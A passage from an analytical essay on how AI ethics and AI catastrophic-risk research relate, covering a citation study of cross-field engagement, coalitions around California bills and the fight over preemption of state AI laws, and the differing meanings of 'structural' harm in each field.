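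The first score, engagement, measures how directly the authors discuss the other field's positions. They get a 1 if they never mention it as a field and a 4 if it is their main subject. Borrowing a method does not count, so a fairness researcher who uses an alignment technique without discussing alignment research still gets a 1. The second score, integration, measures how far the authors bring the two fields' concerns into one framework. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, which gives four combinations:

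| Mode | Engagement | Integration | All papers | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 papers | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 papers | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 papers | 1.48% | 0.34% |

One example of coexistence is a project in which members of the public helped decide how a language model should behave. It used ideas from both fields but hardly discussed safety researchers' concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone's attempt to replace the near-term/long-term distinction is an example of bridging. In one confrontational paper, an AI ethics researcher argues that a system has to work before it can work too well, and so calls fears about loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns".

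The 95.4% figure is probably less bad than it sounds. Most researchers write about narrow problems, and someone who has found a faster way to detect corrupted data has little reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics. Judging whether the figure is unusually high would require the same scores for two neighbouring fields whose researchers get on well, and nobody seems to have produced them. Open hostility is rare in formal papers. Fewer than one in a hundred was confrontational, and in most of those the attack was a side issue.

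Safety papers referred to AI ethics more often than ethics papers referred to safety (40% compared with 25%), but usually in passing. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. This fits Häggström's impression that most of the hostility came from the ethics side, though the numbers are small, with 26 confrontational ethics papers and six from safety. The safety examples that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe also have little to do with the quarrel of 2023. In one, the author argues that machines need to be stable and safe, not fully ethical agents.

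### How reliable are the scores?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the language model by scoring 272 papers themselves. These were the 172 papers it had initially put into one of the three rarer modes and 100 random disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was not very good, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

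They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their scores if the reasons persuaded them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. Reading the reasons may well help a careful reader notice something new, but the higher figures no longer come from independent judges. They might have agreed just as readily with a different model after reading its argument.

The 100 disengaged papers are also a small sample. If 1% of all the papers in that group were misclassified, that would be about 34 papers, more than the whole confrontational group. A random sample of 100 would have about a 37% chance of including none of them. Disengagement would still be above 94%, but comparisons among the rarer modes might change.

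Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge several other limits. They left out blog posts, including those on LessWrong, and missed ethics papers that appeared only in law and philosophy journals. They also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety" as a separate category because they were unsure how it differed from other safety work, though they call it a natural candidate for bridging the two literatures. Their collection of papers ends in July 2025.

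They also found that titles and abstracts in the two fields have become more similar in wording over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. This might be a sign of convergence, but they also raise the possibility that more researchers are using the same few chatbots to polish their abstracts.

### Competition, power and oversight

If structural risk is common ground, it should appear often in papers that draw on both fields, or that belong to one and discuss the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, label the risks and remedies in each, and group the labels into 15 themes. No person independently checked this part of the analysis, so the counts are only a rough guide.

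One theme is that competition makes safety a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all were careful but nobody wants to be careful alone. This theme appears in about 14% to 16% of the papers in each of the three modes, or roughly 23 papers in total. These papers largely agree that competition undermines precautions. They disagree mainly about whether companies and governments can make credible, enforceable promises to cooperate, which is a much narrower dispute than the one over the pause letter.

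The theme also includes subjects such as conflict between countries. The table shows more specific labels and the share of papers in each mode that received them.

| Subject | Coexistence | Confrontation | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect of the social setting in which people use AI | 29% | 34% | 37% |
| Concentration of power | 14% | 19% | 15% |
| Competitive pressure that undermines safety | 8% | 3% | 5% |
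| Many AI systems failing in the same way at once | 4% | 3% | 2% |

Concentrated power came up in about 25 papers and competitive pressure in about ten. So when authors bring the fields together, they are more likely to discuss who controls AI than how rivalry affects its developers, although the effects of rivalry were closer to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's original concern. Confrontational authors raise concentrated power slightly more often than the others do, so discussing it doesn't show that an author wants an alliance between the fields.

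The rarest of the 15 themes is that individually safe systems may be dangerous together. Only six papers discuss it, although Critch and Russell's production web and the 2010 stock-market crash both involve this problem. It is uncommon in safety research too. *Whose Safety?* classes just 19 of its 2,182 safety papers as mainly about the safety of several interacting systems. One reason may be that a researcher can test one model on a laptop but needs far more time and money to study thousands of agents from rival companies. Such failures might still interest both groups. For example, if many employers buy hiring software built on the same model, one flaw could shut the same applicants out of a whole industry.

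The contrast is sharpest on public oversight, such as independent audits and incident reporting. Among bridging papers, 13 of the 38 from safety discuss it, but only one of the 21 from ethics does. Seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers also discuss it. AI ethics researchers have promoted audits for years, so the gap does not reflect a lack of interest. Perhaps they see no need for safety researchers' help with audits and mention the other field mostly to complain that it distracts regulators. With numbers this small, labeling a few papers differently could change the pattern.

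These counts all exclude the disengaged papers, where structural subjects are not especially rare. Across the whole collection, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tagged 75 papers with corporate capture of regulation, 64 with a lack of global coordination and 114 with systemic risks that build up over time. Both fields therefore contain research on structures, but the researchers who do it seldom mention the other field.

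### Should the fields share problems or beliefs?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish three meanings of "bridging": bringing the two communities together, reconciling their moral and political views, and finding research problems that both need to solve. They argue for shared problems, which people can work on without first settling whether longtermism is true, and expect that contact between the communities may follow. They think some disagreements can't be resolved and others reflect legitimate differences in values that a healthy field ought to keep.

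Safeguards on language models are an example. A company might train a model to avoid toxic language, which a safety researcher would normally welcome. But several studies have found that such training, and the filters that detect toxic speech, work badly for speakers of African American English. Suppose a hypothetical filter blocks 90% of abusive messages, along with 2% of harmless messages from most users and 8% of harmless messages from this group. A safety researcher who looks only at the 90% figure would call the filter a success, while an ethics researcher who looks only at the gap between 2% and 8% might want to remove it. Even if they disagree about extinction, they could work together to find a filter that does well on both measures, or at least find out how much less abuse a fairer filter would block.

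Such trade-offs can have deeper causes than a badly designed filter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that it is harder to make learning both robust and private than to achieve either property alone. They also suggest joint work on what tests of AI can establish, the release of models that anyone can download, the safety of many systems operating together, and public oversight of competition between developers.

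This approach does not address some causes of the divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, lobbying or other private influence, and they acknowledge that these may be the main reasons for confrontation. They also say they may undervalue confrontation, since bridging could weaken a demand that ought to stay strong. For example, a critic who thinks a company should not exist has little to gain from helping it build a better filter.

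Their data give another reason for doubt. Both fields have worked for years on explaining what models do, often with the same methods. Yet transparency and explanation methods appear in only 3% to 10% of the papers in the three rarer modes, compared with 19% of the disengaged ones. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers is about making models robust to errors and attacks, while nearly a third deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values an AI system should follow. So far, researchers have mostly discussed the other field when writing about values, and seldom because the two fields share a technical problem.

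## Have the two groups acted together in politics?

The two groups have more reason to cooperate in politics than in research, because passing or defeating a bill requires allies. Since 2023, organisations close to AI ethics and to catastrophic-risk research have sponsored bills, written to governments and bought advertising. They usually publish their reasons and a list of supporters, so anyone can check whether they worked together, and whether they agreed about the causes of harm or only had the same opponent.

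### From Bletchley to California

In November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. Two days before it opened, more than 100 civil-society organisations wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. According to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), their main complaint was that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers whom AI affects most. In the passage that UNI Global Union quoted, they called the summit "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

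Many catastrophic-risk researchers could have agreed with the remark about corporations, which is a structural complaint. But the rest of the sentence dismissed the subject these researchers had spent years asking governments to take seriously. Ekklesia's list of signatories included several large union federations, such as the American AFL-CIO.

The following year, the state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California. It would have required developers of especially advanced AI to assess whether their systems could cause mass casualties or enormous economic damage, and created a state office to oversee them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed three sponsors. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Another was Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on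 economic inequality and corporate power. The third was Encode Justice, a youth group that began in 2020 by opposing a ballot measure to replace cash bail with risk scores.

The sponsors gave different reasons for supporting the bill. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said in a California State Senate press release that it was time to hold big technology companies accountable for their "outsized influence and unchecked power". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm told KQED that many eminent scientists were worried, but that people could support the bill without finding stories about killer machines plausible. The bill offered something to both sponsors, since it would also have set up a public computing cluster so that more people could take part in developing AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The cluster would have partly addressed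 Whittaker's complaint that universities depend on a few companies for computing power.

Most of the opposition came from industry. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) describes letters from Meta, Google and more than 130 startup founders, while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. A group of academic AI researchers also objected. In a statement reported by CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce's news service, they said the bill would damage the economy for the sake of "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits". AI ethics scholars had used similar words about extinction, but these researchers had a different concern, which was to protect California's position as a centre of AI.

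The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as supporters recount in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He had a point, since the bill would not have covered a small model that wrongly denied patients care. But the veto did nothing for those patients, and legislators could have protected them with a second law.

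The alliance survived into 2025, when Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored a milder bill, SB 53, with a new partner, the Secure AI Project. The bill protected employees who report dangers and kept public support for AI research. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, its supporters included Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, and TechEquity Action, which works on housing and labour. Newsom signed the bill that September. No AI ethics research institute sponsored either bill, so the alliance was mainly between catastrophic-risk campaigners and critics of economic power.

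### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a clause to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Common Sense Media (2025), Encode and two other groups quickly organised a letter against it from 77 organisations. In June a larger coalition wrote to the Senate, where the revised clause tied states' broadband funding to accepting the ban.

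The June letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), is the clearest case of the two groups acting together. Its signatories included the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded, and Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for safeguards on advanced AI, also signed. The letter's examples of harm ranged from biased healthcare decisions, sexualised chatbot conversations with children and fake pornography to attacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons. The signatories admitted that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" on parts of the budget bill.

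This comes close to the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas proposed in 2021. Agreement was easy because the ban was broad. It covered "AI systems, AI models, or automated decision systems", so it would have blocked a state's rules on tenant screening along with its rules on dangerous models. Someone who cared about only one of these still had a good reason to oppose the ban. SB 1047, by contrast, offered little to anyone whose main concern was tenant screening.

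The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The coalition can take only some of the credit, because Republican governors and state attorneys general also objected to losing their powers. Demand Progress then wrote to the White House, repeating that companies would escape accountability even for harm they could foresee (Demand Progress, 2025). In November, when supporters of the ban tried to attach it to a defence bill, the number of organisations against it grew to more than 250, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). Congress declined again, but in December President Trump issued an executive order that sought to block state laws without a vote.

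The alliance therefore outlasted its first campaign, though mainly because the threat kept coming back. Its members agreed that states should be able to hold companies to account, and could work together without having to agree on why companies cause harm or what a good federal law would contain.

The membership changed when some of them wrote their own programme. About three weeks after the Senate vote, more than 90 organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan as an alternative to Trump's. The AI Now Institute's list of members included DAIR, Data & Society and Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, but not Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation or the Future of Life Institute. The plan's supporters shared the structural diagnosis that technology companies were writing the rules for their own benefit. They wanted teachers, workers and the communities most affected to decide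 where to use AI, and to be free to reject some systems entirely. They paid particular attention to policing and immigration.

### The "pro-human" coalition

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, built a different alliance in October 2025, when it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Signatories could support the ban because of several risks, including job losses, loss of freedom and extinction. The names it publicised included Bengio and Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates and the actor Stephen Fry, none of whom came from AI ethics.

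In March 2026 the Institute and many other organisations went further and published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Hardin (2026) explains for the Institute in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that the participants wrote it in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. In its 33 principles, the participants repeat the call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. They also oppose AI monopolies, government bailouts and regulatory capture, and demand that executives face criminal penalties if their systems cause catastrophic harm.

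Meredith Whittaker endorsed it, as did Bengio, Stuart Russell and David Krueger. Whittaker had called existential risk a "ghost story", but she could sign without changing her mind, because a ban on superintelligence would restrain the companies she criticises whether or not they could ever build it. This is Futerman's argument for a coalition in practice, and the Institute's language had moved closer to that argument. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, warned that AI companies were concentrating power within "a handful of billionaires and their machines", although Elon Musk's foundation had been the Institute's largest listed donor five years earlier.

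But none of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, biased data or the police, even though the document covers children, families, monopolies, addictive chatbots and legal rights for machines. The closest principles are about liberty, privacy and companies' liability. Leaving out the subject on which AI ethics was founded may have helped to keep religious conservatives and progressives together.

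The four coalitions can be compared through nine organisations that each joined at least one. The June 2025 letter opposed the ban on state laws, and the workers' letter of spring 2026 asked Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI legislation.

| Organisation | June 2025 letter | People's plan, July 2025 | Pro-human declaration, March 2026 | Workers' letter, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
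| DAIR | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI Now Institute | No | Yes | No | No |
| Data & Society | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| TechEquity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public Citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American Federation of Teachers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

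A "no" in the table may mean that nobody asked the organisation to sign or that its staff were busy, not that it refused. Staff can also sign as individuals, as one policy specialist at Americans for Responsible Innovation did with the declaration. Still, the Future of Life Institute never appears in the same column as DAIR or AI Now. The two organisations that signed everything were a consumer group and a teachers' union, neither of which belongs to AI ethics or catastrophic-risk research. They could join campaigns from both sides without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

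The workers' letter is the nearest these organisations came to a shared structural diagnosis. In the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the signatories argue that "persistent power imbalances in the labor market" make the effects of AI on workers worse. They ask for federal protection against discrimination and surveillance at work, and for states to be free to go further. Much of this resembles Iris Marion Young's analysis of the clothing industry. The Future of Life Institute signed only after the organisers had delivered the letter, which required little commitment, but it still endorsed an explanation that starts from employers' power rather than dangerous machines. The letter had not led to any federal law by December 2026.

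In 2023 the AFL-CIO signed the letter that attacked the Bletchley summit's focus on existential risk. In 2026 its Tech Institute endorsed the pro-human declaration, and the federation itself signed the workers' letter alongside the Future of Life Institute. By then the catastrophic-risk campaigners had started talking about jobs, though the unions had not obviously given up their earlier complaint.

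The two groups had practical reasons to act together. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to worry about existential risk. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public still ranked existential risk lowest among concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. Discontent with AI companies gave the campaigners a new audience. The Future of Life Institute began advertising in five states, at a cost of up to $8 million, and agreed to help Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida protect families from harmful AI companions.

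The declaration's backers published a poll of 1,004 likely voters in which 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. This is compatible with the Seismic Foundation's finding, because people may readily agree to a ban when asked and still worry more about their jobs. If so, a politician who wins votes by promising to protect children from chatbots may feel no pressure to act on superintelligence.

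In Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and helped coordinate the declaration, described the problem as a "race to replace" people. A union member may take that phrase to be about employers, a pastor about technology displacing the family, and Krueger about competition between laboratories. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes a campaigner who sorts the movement's concerns into "two big buckets", acute harms and existential threats. A movement can pursue both for a long time, but it needs some way to choose between them when a legislator will grant only one request.

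Some members already had reservations. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but said its provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they became policy. Critics of corporate power care most about those provisions, and a company's lawyers would concentrate on them.

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the debate to the right. The People's AI Action Plan makes this claim hard to accept as it stands, since unions, civil-rights groups and environmentalists had engaged in some detail with AI in workplaces, schools and policing. The claim is fairer if "AI" means systems that could one day do most human work. Even then, Bannon's presence on so many of the lists may have put off the people the article wants to recruit.

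### A shared association

After Bletchley, Stuart Russell chaired a committee that set up the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which was meant to outlast any single campaign. The CDAC Network, whose members help people get information during disasters, says the committee first met in May 2024, as momentum towards international cooperation was stalling, and registered the association as a non-profit that November. According to Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, the committee included Bengio and Tegmark, as well as Alondra Nelson and Kate Crawford, who is known for her work on the labour and natural resources that go into AI.

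Its first conference took place in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit there. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, recommended the talks by Hinton, Russell and Bengio as well as one by Crawford. At the end the association issued ten demands. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* describes some of them, including preventing AI from disrupting institutions and society, and increasing public funding for research. Both of these could appeal to either group. Russell's closing remark, that the world must make sure advanced AI is "not the last event in human history", would have appealed mainly to catastrophic-risk researchers.

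The association grew, and its 2026 conference at UNESCO's headquarters drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. The programme included an index of AI and human rights, described in the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*, and a speaker from WITNESS, which helps people use video to document abuses. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI became an affiliate of the association. The CDAC Network's director joined its council and chairs a working group on transparency and people's "right to know", which could help people like the Dutch parents.

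That is a better record than the campaigns have. The association has lasted for two years without a common opponent, and it gives people from both fields a reason to meet regularly. A mixed programme is weak evidence of joint work, though, as the Honolulu conference of 2019 showed. The association also depends on money from one side. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) announced a $1.95 million grant for general support, which at least leaves the association free to choose its own work. But people who distrust the Future of Life Institute will probably notice who is paying, and a matching grant from a foundation that funds work on discrimination would reassure them more than another panel would.

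### Where the factions stood in autumn 2026

By 2026 two labels were no longer enough to describe the politics of AI. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists, Justen notes that Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren took the same side on an AI bill. Justen discloses working for a journalism centre supported by a large funder of catastrophic-risk research. In a June interview with Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun described "AI populists", who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate power at everyone else's expense. Many of them protest against data centres. A few people had turned to violence, including someone who threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The populists explain harm structurally, but they didn't need either research field to do so.

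Some scholars who also dislike AI companies think protesting against "AI" is a mistake. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that the term has no coherent meaning, so people who attack AI as a single agent help the companies that want it to look like one. Bender rejects the category for similar reasons. Avoiding the term is good advice for anyone drafting a law, because a rule for chatbots may make no sense for a welfare office's risk score. The advice is harder for a coalition to follow. The June 2025 letter attracted so many signatures because a single ban threatened the rules for all these systems at once.

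*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) proposes a position between the camps. Narayanan co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, and he and Kapoor had earlier argued that AI is a "normal" technology. They still expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. But they call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They sort responses to AI by two questions.

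| | Pays little attention to what slows AI's effects | Takes what slows AI's effects seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects AI to transform society** | Many AI executives, and some of their strongest critics | Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, with few others |
| **Doubts it, or doesn't plan for it** | Not discussed | People who want AI to fit existing institutions |

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to explain the difference. An AI executive may predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic replies that clinical trials take years, however quickly a machine designs the drug. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic, but also ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. They approach danger the same way, treating the alignment of AI models as one defence among many. They think society should invest most urgently in resilience,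 since they expect powerful models to remain widely available.

The position gives both groups some reason to cooperate. A catastrophic-risk researcher who wants hospitals to withstand an AI-assisted cyberattack and an AI ethics researcher who wants those hospitals to treat patients fairly would both have to study how hospitals work, and neither would need to know when superintelligence will arrive. Someone who thinks it could arrive within two years may reply that hospitals can't change that fast, and that only slowing AI down would give them time. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a slower pace can give institutions valuable time, so the disagreement is mostly about how much time institutions need and how much they would get.

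AI ethics researchers might have a different objection, that the chart puts people who want to limit the use of AI in the corner that defends existing institutions. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that such people can block improvements, for example through bans on AI-enabled legal advice. A tenant like Sandy, who could never afford a lawyer, might well be better off without those bans. But many critics of AI oppose its use because they think the institution is already unjust, and the Dutch parents, for example, did not want to preserve the tax office as it was.

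Kapoor and colleagues also want serious reform of institutions, so they could probably accept this. But their four main theses don't cover who should control the reforms or who owns the technology. Whittaker and the Future of Life Institute had appeared on the same list in March because of that question, which was also the main subject of the People's AI Action Plan.

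## Did the word "structural" hide different concerns?

By 2026, people from both groups had signed statements that blamed competition, institutions or corporate power for harm from AI, but they may have had different harms in mind. Catastrophic-risk researchers mostly got the word "structural" from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, while AI ethics researchers could draw on decades of work by writers such as Young and Galtung. The table shows how the two uses tend to differ.

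| | Structural risk, in catastrophic-risk research | Structural injustice, in AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining? | Why people reach a result that hardly any of them want | Why an arrangement lasts when it hurts some people and suits others |
| Who suffers? | Possibly everyone, including the people who took the decisions | Mostly people with little money or power |
| Who is responsible? | Perhaps nobody in particular | Everyone who takes part, and powerful people most of all |
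| What counts as evidence? | Incentives, historical comparisons, models and scenarios | Records, audits and the accounts of people who have already suffered |
| What would help? | An agreement that someone can enforce | New rules, a different owner, a say for the people affected, or no system at all |

There are exceptions to every row.

### An unwanted outcome, or one that suits somebody

Zwetsloot and Dafoe list segregation, climate change and war among bad outcomes that can happen "without anyone necessarily wanting or intending them to". The economist Thomas Schelling showed that if families merely prefer not to be heavily outnumbered on their own street, they can end up in almost completely separate neighbourhoods that few of them would have chosen. But in the United States many people did choose segregation. Sellers wrote clauses into deeds to keep Black buyers out, lenders refused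 mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, and white families who could get mortgages benefited.

The word "necessarily" allows both explanations, but they lead to different research. Someone using Schelling's model would look for a way to help families coordinate, while someone who has read the deeds would ask who still gains from the arrangement and how hard they would fight to keep it.

Soon afterwards, Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that efforts focused on single companies or countries are appropriate "for risks such as accidental algorithmic bias". Suppose a bank trains a lending program on records from a segregated city. Because people from certain districts repaid less often, the program turns down their neighbours too. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account the segregation is structural, yet they might leave the bank to fix the resulting bias alone. Perhaps by "accidental" they meant only mistakes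 such as a bad sample, in which case there is no contradiction.

The word "countries" is also broad. A parliament can rewrite its housing law without another country's agreement, just as the Dutch parliament could have softened its rules on childcare allowances. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, whose hardest cases involve rival states, see domestic problems as easier because a government can impose a solution at home. But many of the harms that AI ethics researchers study happen inside one country, where the government already had that power and used it badly or not at all.

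Zwetsloot and Dafoe end with some optimism that rivals can cooperate once leaders realise that "structural risks are also collective risks", because there are then "mutual gains to be had". That is true of nuclear war, which both sides want to avoid, but less true of Sandy and her landlord. If the landlord gives up the three months' deposit, Sandy gains and the landlord takes on more risk.

### Two laboratories and everyone else

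An example with invented numbers shows when mutual gains are enough. Two AI laboratories each decide whether to test a product carefully or rush it out. The table gives their profits, with laboratory A's first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by rushing, and the same is true of B. So both rush and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both were careful. A regulator who enforces an agreement to be careful raises each laboratory's payoff from 2 to 3, so the laboratories might even ask for one.

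Now suppose the product also harms other people by a total of 5, however carefully the laboratories test it. For example, a hiring program might work exactly as intended and shut some applicants out of work. The agreement doesn't reduce this harm, but an economist who added up everyone's gains and losses would still call the agreement a success, because the total rises from −1 (4 for the laboratories minus 5) to +1 (6 minus 5).

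To help the outsiders, the regulator could charge each laboratory 2.5, which is half the damage. Each would then keep 0.5 of its 3. If each can earn 1 by withdrawing the product and doing something else, both will withdraw, and the outsiders will lose nothing. (This assumes that the agreement to be careful still holds, and that neither laboratory earns more when the other leaves.) The total is +2, the best result so far, but each laboratory has gone from 3 to 1. Each would therefore gain by spending anything less than 2 on lobbying that was sure to stop the charge.

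*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats concentrated power as a structural condition because those with the most influence over AI development "have strong incentives to resist environmental regulation". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the race between developers as one risk, and the centralisation of power with an unfair distribution of benefits as a separate one.

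The illustration separates them more sharply than usually happens in practice, because careful testing often protects outsiders too. If it cut their loss from 5 to 1, the agreement would be worth 4 to them and only 2 to the two laboratories combined. The person killed by the Uber car was an outsider, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a technology creates trade-offs "between private gain and public harm". Their idea of structure therefore includes people outside the race, but a researcher who looks only for races could easily miss the harm that remains when everyone is careful.

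### Who is to blame?

The two uses also differ over blame. In the comments under Krueger's 2023 post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind defended the word "accident". He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounded more as if there was "no specific person or organization that was in the wrong".

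Krueger called this a good point and could see a rhetorical argument against the term. But he thought talk of accidents would lead people to believe developers just needed to be more careful, when their incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful.

Two years later, the DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues summarised structural risks as harms where "no single agent is at fault". Its longer definition depends instead on whether one change could have prevented the harm. Suppose ten companies each release a chatbot that they know encourages gambling. Stopping one of them achieves little, because its users move to the other nine, so the harm counts as structural under the longer definition. Yet all ten companies are at fault. The phrase "no single agent" could mean that many agents share the blame, but a reader might well take it to mean that nobody is to blame.

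Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, uses "structural harm" for things that somebody is plainly responsible for: racist predictive policing, discriminatory insurance premiums, and software that sets gig workers' pay to maximise a platform's profits. Deepak P. calls such systems "intentionally harmful" and fears that companies will sell them under the label of "safe AI".

In one of Deepak P.'s examples, an AI system rejects a job application for reasons linked to the applicant's gender or race. If the company doesn't have to explain the decision, the applicant has no proof and can hardly complain. Deepak P. calls this misalignment, and Shah and colleagues use the same word for unfair loan decisions. But Shah and colleagues look for the fault in the model or its training, while Deepak P. complains that debates about AI safety have hardly touched on making companies disclose their code and data,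 the objectives they build in, or the reasons for each decision.

Philosophers who study structural injustice also disagree about intentions. Maeve McKeown argues that some of it is "deliberate", because powerful people knowingly maintain it for their own benefit. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, objects that McKeown does not analyse intention closely enough or explain what makes an outcome an injustice.

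So people's opinions about blame do not depend only on which group they belong to. Krueger, who wrote that AI developers "should have known better", is closer to Deepak P. and McKeown than to Shah. Young would partly agree with Shah, since she thought blame was often the wrong response to structural injustice. But she still held that the people who take part in it have to do something about it, and people can easily take "nobody was in the wrong" as permission to do nothing.

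### "Too political"

The same exchange contains a clearer sign of different priorities. A reader, Evan Murphy, thought "misuse" was still a good name for people using an obedient AI system for "unsavory things". Krueger partly agreed, but wanted to stay "squarely focused" on extinction, because lesser harms easily become "too political, making coordination harder".

This advice makes sense as a tactic, because almost everyone opposes human extinction, while people sincerely disagree about how the police should behave and what employers should pay. But an AI ethics researcher could hardly follow it, because most of their subject, including every item on Deepak P.'s list, is political in Krueger's sense. Extinction risk soon becomes political too, as the supporters of SB 1047 discovered when technology companies lobbied against their bill.

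One remark in a forum is weak evidence about a whole field, or even about Krueger. He later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is largely about states and economies, and endorsed a declaration that opposes AI monopolies. He either changed his mind or had only meant that campaigners should choose their message carefully.

### What each side would investigate

Kilian studies "emergent, system-level dynamics", patterns that appear when many people, organisations and machines interact. Researchers rely on history, models and scenarios to study these patterns because they can't find them by examining one decision. By contrast, Deepak P.'s rejected applicant needs to know the reasons behind one particular decision.

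The two kinds of inquiry come closest when researchers study how organisations fail. In their comparison with Challenger and other disasters, Barkett and colleagues ask whether the institutions that build AI are predisposed to drift toward failure. *Unsafe at any AUC*, written for responsible AI researchers, also starts from past disasters and attributes risk to a system's structure. It rejects the older "Swiss cheese" model, which assumes that failures are random, and recommends eliminating hazards by design where possible. In both papers, "structural" refers to habits and pressures that an investigator could find in meeting notes and budgets.

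But a crash is bad for the company as well as for the passengers. Boeing would have been better off fixing the 737 MAX in time, so an investigator could appeal to the company's own interests. A gig-work platform, by contrast, could learn every lesson from Challenger, never lose a customer's data, and still pay its drivers as little as possible.

### Can a vague word help people cooperate?

Scott Emmons, another reader of Krueger's post, asked where the term "structural" came from, since the literature he knew used "systemic". Someone answered that they had learned it from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, which was on the reading list of an introductory AI safety course. Nobody mentioned Young or Galtung. Some catastrophic-risk researchers were probably using the word without knowing that another field had used it for decades.

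That need not stop people working together. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) coined the term "boundary object" for something that different groups share but use in different ways. It must be flexible enough to meet each group's needs, yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites".

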